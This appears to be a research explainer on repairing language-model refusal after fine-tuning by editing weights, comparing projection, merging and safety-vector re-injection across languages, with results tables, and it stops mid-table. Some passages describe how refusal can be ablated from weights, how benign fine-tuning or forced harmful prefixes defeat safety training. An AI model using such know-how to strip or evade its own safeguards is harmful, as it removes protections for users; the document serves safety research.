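# Whether safety restored by editing model weights holds across languages, code, images, tool use and long conversations

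## How weight edits restore safety, and what even coverage means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to continue text, which leaves it able to answer almost any question, including how to break into a house. In alignment, developers then train it on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers, and it learns, among other habits, to refuse harmful requests. Companies and researchers often fine-tune the aligned model, which means training it a little further on their own data to improve it at something like medicine, code or Hindi. Fine-tuning tends to weaken refusal, even when the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intended that result.

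Weight-space restoration repairs a model's safety by doing arithmetic on its weights, which takes less compute than more safety training and doesn't require full retraining. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library of such repairs and reports that they run in seconds. Each repair involves three checkpoints, or saved sets of weights: the original (aligned) model, the fine-tuned model and the restored model. Researchers often test the restored model on a list of single harmful questions in English. But people also make harmful requests in Swahili, as coding jobs, in images, as tasks for a model that operates software tools, or bit by bit over a long conversation. Each of these forms is a setting, and a repair that works in one may not work in the others.

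### What refusal looks like inside a model

As a model reads a prompt it computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) and at every layer, a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations over harmful instructions, did the same over harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

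They computed this at several layers and token positions, kept the most effective candidate, and named it the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the component of the activations along $r$ stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

The refusal direction belongs to activations, which change with every prompt, but a fixed edit to the weights can still affect refusal. Arditi and colleagues permanently disabled refusal by replacing each matrix $W$ that writes into the activations with $W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Since a weight edit can remove refusal, it is at least plausible that restoration, which also edits weights, can bring it back.

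A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for eleven groups of refusals, though steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, also notes that the original demonstration was in English.

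Refusal also depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that changes a model's output probabilities mainly over those tokens. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. When the researchers forced the unaligned base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. Conversely, when they started the answer with enough harmful tokens, aligned models continued it harmfully more than half the time.

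Further training can easily remove a safeguard that thin. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed the most.

### How harmless data weaken refusal

Harmful examples are not necessary. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that ordinary benign datasets also weaken safety, though to a lesser extent. The lesser extent can still be large. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured unsafe-response rates of up to 85.7 percent after 100 benign examples, in models that had started near zero. (The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer; many papers call it attack success rate.)

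The kind of data used in benign fine-tuning strongly affects how much a model's refusal weakens. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight models. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. After light training on 1,600 general instruction-and-answer examples, it complied with 34 to 59 percent, depending on the dataset and the random seed. After the same amount of training on maths word problems or medical exam questions, it complied with 1.4 percent or less.

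Cao and colleagues also tested what fine-tuning had broken. They fitted a simple classifier to the original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the classifier still told harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every model. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the models that had lost refusal, against 87 percent in those that had kept it. The models still encode the information that a request is harmful, but the link between that information and refusal weakens. Guo and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that a fixed refusal-style opening, with no change to any weight, could cut the unsafe-response rate by 50 percent.

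The surviving signal is the best reason to expect that a small weight edit could work, since the edit would have to reconnect something the model already has rather than teach it from scratch. This reason is weaker outside English because Cao and colleagues used only English data. They also left open whether anyone can use the signal to restore refusal.

### The damage depends on the language

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English question-and-answer pairs into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on each language separately, using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the full weights. They then tested each model on 440 harmful prompts,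 once in English and once in the language it was trained on. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the three smallest models complied with before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | (same test) |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
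| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | (same test) |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | (same test) |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Training on Hindi data weakened Gemma's English refusals more than training on English data did. The same Hindi data made Llama less safe in English and apparently safer in Hindi, although a gentler training setting reversed the Hindi result, to 25.3 percent. A larger, four-billion-parameter Gemma model barely changed after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Qwen's falling numbers probably don't mean it became safer, because it also answered fewer harmless questions, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down.

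The exact figures deserve some caution. The main experiments used models of up to four billion parameters, though a smaller check on models of 8 and 14 billion gave a similar mixture of rises and falls. For the non-English tests, the researchers translated the answers back into English before an automatic judge scored them. In a manual check, the translations were accurate for at least 91 percent of answers in most languages, but only 74 percent in Irish and Tagalog. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how far such judges can be trusted in each language. Still, translation errors are unlikely to explain differences of 20 or 40 points, so a repair starts from an uneven loss of safety. Hawkins and colleagues measured that loss but did not test any repair.

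### Three ways to edit the weights

Write $\theta_o$ for the weights of the original model and $\theta_f$ for those of the fine-tuned one. Their difference, $\Delta = \theta_f - \theta_o$, is the task vector, and it contains everything fine-tuning did, wanted and unwanted. Two of the three repairs also need a safety vector, the weights of an aligned model minus those of a less safe version of it:

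$$s = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Projection keeps or removes the part of the update that lies in a chosen subspace. The best-known version comes from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. Layer by layer, they subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get a matrix $V$ (the published base and chat versions of a model will do), and project the LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto it:

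$$\hat C\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

They then replace a layer's update with its projection if the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise keep the original update. Because the matrix inverse is slow to compute, they normally use a shortcut, $C = VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two formulas agree when $V$ is a single column of length one, but generally differ. The shortcut gives more weight to the directions in which alignment moved the model furthest, while the exact formula treats all directions alike and leaves the update unchanged when $V$ is square and full rank. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) defines its safety subspace more selectively, using only the few strongest directions of the safety vector in each layer.

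Hsu and colleagues used projection to cut the unsafe-response rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca, a benign instruction dataset, from 86.67 to 6.67 percent. The original model's rate was 3.03 percent. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. Some of the benefit of projection may come from shrinking the update rather than redirecting it. In one training set-up in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), projection at the strictest threshold brought refusal back to between 0.80 and 0.94, on a scale where 1 is complete. Scaling the update down to the same size brought it back to between 0.28 and 0.70, and projecting onto a random subspace did very little. Researchers also disagree about whether safety occupies a separable subspace.

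Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest form, which Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested on three models, the partner is the original model itself:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_o + \lambda\,\theta_f, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

This is the same as $\theta_o + \lambda\Delta$, which keeps the update at a fraction of its strength. Averaging works here because both models come from the same checkpoint and their weights remain close, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound on the loss of quality from averaging, which grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights. Other versions merge with a different, safer relative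 of the model, or choose $\lambda$ separately for each layer, so that $\lambda = 0$ restores the partner's layer and $\lambda = 1$ keeps the fine-tuned one. Editing only selected layers does less damage to the new skill if the right layers are chosen, but Seth and colleagues observe that more targeted edits depend more on having correctly located safety in the model.

Delta re-injection adds a scaled safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

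$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_f + \gamma s$$

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version RESTA and reported that it reduced harmful answers in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They assume that fine-tuning adds a useful task shift but also moves the model backwards along $s$ by an amount $\lambda$ (not the merging weight). Adding $\gamma s$ leaves a remaining loss of $(\lambda-\gamma)s$. If $\gamma$ is too small, some of the damage remains. If it is too large, the model moves past where it started and will probably over-refuse. Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, so they fixed $\gamma$ at 0.5 throughout. They built $s$ by training the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracting the result from the aligned model. They did not use the base model because the step from base to chat model contains helpfulness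 as well as safety.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, $(x, y)$. The original sits at $(0, 1)$ and its unsafe version at $(0, 0)$, so $s = (0, 1)$. Fine-tuning moves the model to $(0.8, 0.4)$, which makes the task vector $(0.8, -0.6)$. The first weight carries the new skill. Let the tendency to refuse equal $y$ in English and $y - 0.5x$ in a second setting, such as Swahili, where the new skill interferes with refusal. Fine-tuning then lowers the tendency to refuse from 1 to 0.4 in English and from 1 to 0 in Swahili.

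| | Weights | New skill | English | Swahili | Loss recovered, English | Loss recovered, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Projection onto $s$ | (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 40% |
| Merging, $\lambda = 0.5$ | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Re-injection, $\gamma = 0.6$ | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100% | 60% |

Projection does not improve safety in English in this toy model. The update and its projection have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so any threshold above that triggers the edit. Safe LoRA then keeps the part of the update along the safety vector, whichever way it points, and deletes the rest. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that the danger lies in the part that departs from the alignment matrix. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute it to a backward step along the safety vector, which is what the toy model assumes,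 at least in English. Experiments on real networks would have to show which hypothesis is more accurate. If they are right to different degrees in different settings, the two repairs will restore safety in different settings.

Merging recovers the same share of the loss in both settings. If refusal changes linearly with the weights, this is true for any number of settings, and merging also removes the same share of the new skill. Real networks are not linear, so the result does not guarantee equal recovery in practice, but it is a reason to measure merging across settings.

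### Three meanings of "even"

Re-injection in the toy example added 0.6 to both settings but recovered different shares of the loss. Merging recovered equal shares by adding different amounts. Either could claim to be even. With real models the quantities are unsafe-response rates: $u_o$ for the original model, $u_f$ for the fine-tuned and $u_r$ for the restored. A repair might be even because the rate drops by the same number of percentage points, $u_f - u_r$, in every setting. It might be even because the recovery fraction is the same,

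$$R = \frac{u_f - u_r}{u_f - u_o}$$

that is, because it brings back the same share of the safety lost in fine-tuning. Or it might be even because the same residual rate, $u_r$, remains everywhere. For the Alpaca-tuned model that Hsu and colleagues repaired, the drop is 80 points, the recovery fraction about 96 percent and the residual rate 6.67 percent.

The three senses come apart as soon as settings start from different places. Take an invented model whose unsafe-response rate goes from 5 to 45 percent in English when someone fine-tunes it, and from 20 to 80 percent in Swahili. Three repairs all bring English down to 15 percent, a drop of 30 points and a recovery of 75 percent. They differ in Swahili:

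| Repair | Restored rate, Swahili | Drop | Recovery fraction | Even in which sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30 points | 50% | Equal drop |
| B | 35% | 45 points | 75% | Equal recovery |
| C | 15% | 65 points | 108% | Equal residual rate |

Repair A's coverage would look even if a paper reported only the drop in successful harmful requests, although half of those in Swahili still succeeded. Repair C has to make the model safer in Swahili than it was before fine-tuning, which goes beyond restoring safety.

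Something similar would happen with the Gemma model that Hawkins and colleagues trained on Hindi, which lost 46.6 points in English and 25.4 in Hindi. A 25-point repair in each language would recover 98 percent of the loss in Hindi, leaving a residual rate of 17 percent, and 54 percent of the loss in English, leaving a residual rate of about 52 percent.

The residual rate matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model. The recovery fraction is a fairer measure of the repair itself, because it excludes weaknesses the original model already had. But it requires testing all three checkpoints in every setting, and it is unreliable when fine-tuning did little damage. If the loss in the denominator is only two points, one point of noise shifts the fraction by 50 percent. The fraction is meaningless where fine-tuning lowered the unsafe-response rate, as it did for Llama in Hindi, because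 there is no loss to recover.

### Training data and test setting

The kinds of data used to fine-tune a model can easily be mistaken for the settings in which its safety was tested. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned their models on four kinds of data, including code and tool use, then measured safety by directly giving the models harmful instructions from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. Their results provide evidence about whether merging can repair a model that has learned to call tools, but not about whether the repaired model would refuse to carry out a harmful tool call or write harmful code.

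The fine-tuning data determines how much safety there is to restore. The maths-tuned Llama of Cao and colleagues still refused almost all harmful requests, so any repair applied to it would have looked successful. Measuring how far a repair reaches is a separate task, which requires keeping the same fine-tuned model, varying the form of the harmful request, and recording how often the original, fine-tuned and restored models refuse each form. Hawkins and colleagues varied both training and test language, but they tested each model only in English and its own training language. For most combinations of the nine languages, even the damage before any repair therefore remains unmeasured.

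## Adding back a safety vector: English, Chinese and Vietnamese tests

In an early experiment close to that design, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"), their form of delta re-injection, on Llama-2-7B-Chat in February 2024. They asked the original, fine-tuned and restored models the same harmful questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, so readers can calculate a recovery fraction for each language from their tables. Llama-2 is several generations old, and its absolute rates are a poor guide to current models. The differences between languages are more interesting, because the safety vector came entirely from English questions.

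### How the researchers made the vector

The researchers took the 100 harmful questions used to make the safety vector from CatQA, a 550-question benchmark they wrote. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the English Alpaca dataset, asked it all 550 questions, and sampled 100 that it answered harmfully, spread across the categories of harm. They trained the unsafe copy of the model on those answers. They made one vector with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and reused each vector for every model trained by the same method.

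All the repairs used the fixed strength of $\gamma = 0.5$. Some also used DARE ("drop and rescale"), which sets a random 30 percent of the entries in the task vector to zero and divides the others by 0.7 to keep each entry's expected value the same. The researchers reasoned that much of what fine-tuning changes is redundant, and that the safety vector should have more effect when fewer changes oppose it. Adding DARE changed the unsafe-response rates of the English-tuned models by only about a point, lowering them with LoRA and raising them with full fine-tuning. The researchers did not use DARE in the Chinese and Vietnamese tests, and all the RESTA figures below are without it.

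They repaired models fine-tuned on five datasets: the English, Chinese and Hindi versions of Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, and GSM8K (school maths problems). To preserve the models' English, they mixed about 50,000 English examples into each of the Chinese and Hindi sets, which were about that size themselves, so the "Chinese-tuned" model was trained on roughly as much English as Chinese.

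CatQA covers 11 categories of harm, taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Each category has five subcategories of ten questions. The questions range from making nerve gas to exploiting tax loopholes in retirement, and each counts equally towards the score. An unaligned language model, which the researchers chose not to name, helped write the questions and translated them into Chinese and Vietnamese. A proficient speaker corrected the translations. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers dropped any that GPT-4's content filter prevented it from labelling.

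### Recovery in each language

The table shows results for the model fine-tuned on English Alpaca with LoRA. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of CatQA questions that each checkpoint answered harmfully.

| Test language | Original | Fine-tuned | Restored | Drop (points) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.18 | 33.21 | 13.54 | 19.67 | 63% |
| Vietnamese | 10.20 | 53.82 | 29.51 | 24.31 | 56% |
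| Chinese | 15.32 | 54.59 | 36.66 | 17.93 | 46% |

For English, the recovery fraction is

$$R = \frac{33.21 - 13.54}{33.21 - 2.18} = \frac{19.67}{31.03} \approx 0.63$$

The rate of harmful answers fell by fairly similar amounts in the three languages, and most in Vietnamese. The recovery fraction was highest in English. The rates after the repair differ far more. The restored model answered 13.54 percent of the questions harmfully in English and 36.66 percent in Chinese, which is higher than the English rate before the repair.

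Part of the difference comes from the original model, which already answered 15.32 percent of the Chinese questions harmfully. But the restored model's harmful-answer rate was still above the original's by 11.4 percentage points in English, 19.3 in Vietnamese and 21.3 in Chinese, with the Chinese increase almost twice the English one.

With 550 questions per test, each recovery fraction has a standard error of roughly five or six points, if the tests are treated as independent. The eight-point gap between English and Vietnamese could therefore easily be chance. The 18-point gap between English and Chinese is less likely to be chance, though a single model would still be weak evidence for it.

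### A repeated pair of numbers

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the same tests on a Chinese-tuned model and on fully fine-tuned versions of both. Each cell below gives the restored model's unsafe-response rate, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

| Method | Fine-tuning data | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | English | 13.54 (63%) | 29.51 (56%)* | 36.66 (46%) |
| LoRA | Chinese | 14.98 (62%) | 25.27 (65%)* | 38.90 (42%) |
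| Full | English | 9.38 (77%) | 26.36 (60%) | 29.51 (64%)* |
| Full | Chinese | 7.09 (82%) | 21.81 (61%) | 25.27 (71%)* |

The cells with asterisks probably contain an error. The restored rates for LoRA in Vietnamese, 25.27 and 29.51, are identical to the rates for full fine-tuning in Chinese. Two different experiments are very unlikely to produce the same pair of numbers to two decimal places. The repetition appears in both the preprint and the conference version, so we can't tell which numbers are right by comparing them.

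The numbers don't prove that the Chinese results are the copy, even though they come later in the table. Both suspect pairs fit the pattern in English, where full fine-tuning left lower residual rates than LoRA, so it is safest to rely on neither. The paper's headline reduction of 24.54 points in Chinese after full fine-tuning is therefore in doubt, as is its average reduction of more than 22 points across the Chinese and Vietnamese tests. That average would fall to 21.6 points without the suspect Chinese results, or to 21.1 without the suspect Vietnamese ones.

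In a smaller inconsistency, the paper's text reverses the table's rates for the original model, giving 10.20 percent for Chinese and 15.32 percent for Vietnamese. The calculations here follow the table because its caption and arithmetic agree. If the text were right, the English-tuned LoRA model would have recovered 63 percent of its loss in Vietnamese, the same as in English, and only 40 percent in Chinese.

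Four comparisons between English and another language avoid the suspect cells. They cover the two LoRA models in Chinese and the two fully fine-tuned models in Vietnamese. In all four, the recovery fraction is 17 to 21 points higher in English. This consistency is better evidence of uneven recovery than any single row, although all four models are variants of Llama-2-7B-Chat and answered translations of the same questions. The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is less informative, because the researchers used a different safety vector for each.

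### How far an English vector reaches

The safety vector reduced harmful answers in every language tested, even though it was built from 100 English questions. In that sense, Bhardwaj and colleagues are right to conclude that it generalizes across languages. But the share of lost safety it restored varied by language, and it left far more harmful answers in Chinese and Vietnamese than in English.

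One possible explanation is that the English test was too easy. The 100 questions used to make the vector came from CatQA itself, chosen because an English-tuned model had answered them harmfully. The English-tuned LoRA model answered roughly 180 CatQA questions harmfully, about a third of the total, so more than half of its failures could have been used to make the vector. If the repair had fixed only those 100 questions, the English rate of harmful answers would have fallen by 18 points, close to the actual drop of 19.67. The Chinese and Vietnamese tests use translations of the same questions, so the repair would lose any advantage that came from the exact English wording.

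Three other English benchmarks suggest that this overlap isn't the main explanation. On HarmfulQA, whose categories don't overlap with CatQA's, the English-tuned LoRA model fell from 19.48 percent to 7.69 percent, compared with 1.53 percent for the original model, a recovery of 66 percent. The same calculation gives 71 percent on AdversarialQA, a set of harmful instructions, and 74 percent on DangerousQA, a set of toxic questions. If the vector were mainly fitted to its 100 questions, recovery should have been lower on these benchmarks than on CatQA. The English advantage is therefore probably real, but the paper has no equivalent Chinese or Vietnamese benchmarks to confirm it.

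Uneven recovery also puts pressure on the assumption behind RESTA, that fine-tuning moves a model backwards along the safety vector by some amount $\lambda$. Suppose this is the only source of the damage, and that the rate of harmful answers changes in proportion to the distance moved. Fine-tuning then does damage proportional to $\lambda$, and the repair undoes an amount proportional to $\gamma$. The proportions cancel, which gives

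$$R = \frac{\gamma}{\lambda}$$

in every language. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the English result implies that $\lambda$ is about 0.79, and the Chinese result implies about 1.10. The same model cannot have moved two different distances. Either harmful answers don't change in proportion to distance, which is quite plausible for a neural network, or fine-tuning also caused damage in Chinese that lies outside the English vector. The toy model with two weights had damage of this second kind, but the RESTA results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

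Testing several values of $\gamma$ in each language would help. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied it for the Chinese-tuned model, but measured safety on the English version of CatQA. As $\gamma$ rose to 1, safety approached the original model's level and performance on the fine-tuning task changed little. Half strength was therefore cautious for English and may have been too weak for Chinese. Whether a larger $\gamma$ would have closed the gap, or caused over-refusal in English first, is untested.

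### The code-tuned and Hindi-tuned models

Among the LoRA models, the one fine-tuned on coding instructions had the highest unsafe response rate on English CatQA after RESTA. Fine-tuning raised its rate from 2.18 to 46.39 percent, and RESTA lowered it to 20.93 percent. RESTA reversed 58 percent of the increase, not far below the 63 percent for the English-tuned model, so the high remaining rate mostly reflects how much safety the model lost in fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on the same data, RESTA lowered the rate from 26.98 to 3.85 percent, reversing 93 percent of the increase.

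The researchers never gave the restored model a programming task with a harmful purpose. CatQA includes a malware category, but its questions are ordinary English ones about how to make ransomware or spyware. The researchers also repaired a Hindi-tuned model, and its rate fell from 21.16 to 6.20 percent, but they asked it nothing harmful in Hindi.

Adding the safety vector slightly lowered the coding model's score on HumanEval, a test of programming ability. The LoRA version had gained about four points from fine-tuning and lost about one of them. In maths, the LoRA model's score did not change. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024), however, reports a substantial loss in mathematical reasoning with RESTA. The side effects evidently depend on the set-up, so it is risky to assume that a larger $\gamma$ would be harmless elsewhere.

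### Later tests and criticisms of RESTA

In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) tested RESTA in 12 languages as a baseline for their own method. On MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful questions in many languages, RESTA lowered the unsafe-response rate in high-resource languages, such as English, Chinese and Spanish, from 30–40 percent to 30–35 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 28–30 percent to 20–25 percent for Qwen 2. They describe similar trends in languages with less training data. These improvements are modest, but Banerjee and colleagues were using the vector to make the original instruction-tuned models safer, and nobody had fine-tuned those models further. The results therefore do not show how much of the safety lost in fine-tuning RESTA can recover.

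*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) gives two reasons to expect weak transfer. The vector depends heavily on which harms appear in the data used to make the unsafe copy, and adding it to all the weights gives no control over the neurons that serve particular languages. The HarmfulQA result is some evidence against the first reason, at least in English. The second fits the lower recovery in Chinese and Vietnamese, but it is hard to test with RESTA's data because the researchers never built a vector from Chinese or Vietnamese questions.

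*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) did vary the source language, for a different weight edit that strengthens refusal in chat models. Edits based on either English or Arabic prompts improved safety in both languages, although transfer was weaker for one model, Yi-6B-Chat, particularly in Arabic. An edit based on English prompts can therefore improve safety in another language, but the size of the improvement seems to depend partly on the model.

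### Adding a whole chat model's training

A few months before RESTA, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tried a broader version of the same arithmetic. They wanted chat models in languages that Llama-2 handled poorly. The usual route is to continue pretraining the base model on text in the new language, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They replaced some or all of that second stage with a subtraction and an addition:

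$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{adapted}} + \tau$$

Here $\theta_{\text{adapted}}$ is the base model after further training in the new language, and $\tau$ is the chat vector. The chat vector contains everything that Llama-2's developers added between the base and chat versions, including conversation, helpfulness and refusal. Huang and colleagues wanted this mixture, which Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided.

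The main experiment tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 adapted to Traditional Chinese. It used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven safety scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in the four scenarios where the models differed most.

| Model | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, adapted and fine-tuned | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 |
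| Same model plus chat vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Chat model, adapted and fine-tuned | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 |

Adding the English chat vector made the Chinese model much safer than it had been, and safer than Llama-2-Chat given the same Chinese training. This supports the idea that refusal learned mostly in English can carry over to a model adapted to another language. It doesn't quite test restoration, because the model that received the vector came from the unaligned base and had never had Llama-2-Chat's safety training to lose. Huang and colleagues also gave no score for the unadapted Llama-2-Chat on these prompts, so a recovery fraction can't be calculated.

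Adding the chat vector sometimes made a model reply in English as well as making it safer. With the vector added at full strength, another model, Chinese-LLaMA-13B, gave only 20.9 percent of its replies to the Chinese safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised that share to 99.9 percent, but the unsafe-response rate rose from 2.5 to 47.5 percent on insults and from 0.5 to 17 percent on crime. These results show that a model can have a low unsafe-response rate on Chinese prompts while rarely replying in Chinese. They don't prove that the model was safe only when it replied in English, because a smaller vector also carries less safety training. A version with additional Chinese instruction training replied entirely in Chinese with the half-strength vector and was unsafe at most 1.5 percent of the time in any scenario. But that version had been unsafe at most 5 percent of the time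 even without the vector, so there was little room for improvement.

Huang and colleagues also tested a conversation of several turns, but used only one harmless example. They told each model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt" and later checked whether it had. The model that started from Llama-2-Chat forgot the phrase after its Chinese training, which contained only single exchanges. The model with the chat vector remembered it. The vector can apparently transfer some ability to follow a conversation, but one example is not enough to tell how often it does, and they did not test any conversation that built up to a harmful request. For Korean, they measured only how well the model followed instructions.

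*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) later extended the chat vector to Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models with the vector scored better on average than the original chat models on translated versions of ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which test whether a model assigns higher probability to benign sentences than to hateful ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the Llama model with the vector scored 11 points below the original chat model.

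Much of the gain on the two hate-speech tests may come from better knowledge of the language rather than from the vector. Chat models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained further on text in the new language, without any repair, also beat the originals on both tests. None of the three tests measures refusal, so we still don't know whether a chat vector restores it in Amharic or Burmese.

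## Merging an English safety model into Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu models

A repair built in English seems most likely to fail in low-resource languages, which have little training text. Shin and Hwang (2026) tested three such languages (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu) and Korean in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They trained one model to refuse harmful requests in English, then merged it with models tuned for each language.

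### How the merge chooses between two models

Shin and Hwang started from two aligned models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 8B. For each language they fine-tuned a copy on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions, and they fine-tuned another copy on 2,000 English safety examples. They then merged this English safety model with the model for each language, which needed no further training.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. For each layer $l$, Shin and Hwang measured how far training had moved the weights, relative to their original size, and then what share of the model's total movement fell in that layer:

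$$n_l = \frac{\lVert \theta_l^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_l^{\text{original}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l^{\text{original}} \rVert}, \qquad p_l = \frac{n_l}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The rule subtracts the language model's share from the safety model's, $d_l = p_l^{\text{safe}} - p_l^{\text{language}}$. If $d_l$ is above 0.001, the layer comes from the safety model. If it is below −0.001, the layer comes from the language model. If it is in between, the two models' layers are blended equally. A layer with 4 percent of the safety model's movement and 3 percent of the language model's would come entirely from the safety model. A module-wise version applies the same rule separately to each layer's self-attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and its feed-forward module, which processes each token on its own.

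The shares add up to one in both models, so the rule depends on where each round of training concentrated its changes, not on how large they were overall. It also doesn't measure whether a layer matters for refusal. Shin and Hwang found that safety training changed the middle layers relatively more, while language training changed the bottom and top layers relatively more, but the pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili.

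They compared their rule with a fixed swap, which takes Llama's bottom eight and top four layers from the language model and the rest from the safety model. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced this swap to combine language ability with mathematical skill. In that paper, it worked especially well for Swahili and Telugu, where the merged models outscored both of the models they were made from.

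### Llama 3.1: similar averages, different coverage

The harmful questions came from MultiJail, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It contains 315 English prompts, most taken from conversations in which people tried to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, including Korean, Bengali and Swahili but not Telugu. Shin and Hwang used GPT-4o to translate the prompts into both Telugu and Korean.

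The table shows how often Llama gave unsafe responses. Shin and Hwang prompted Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose Google model, to classify the answers.

| Model | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.8 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 47.4 | 46.0 |
| Language-tuned | 57.9 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| English safety model | 11.8 | 20.0 | 33.4 | 31.5 | 24.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.5 | 34.0 | 44.8 | 38.1 | 34.9 |
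| TIES | 42.5 | 28.6 | 39.7 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| DARE | 29.2 | 34.6 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| Fixed layer swap | 23.6 | 27.3 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 31.5 |
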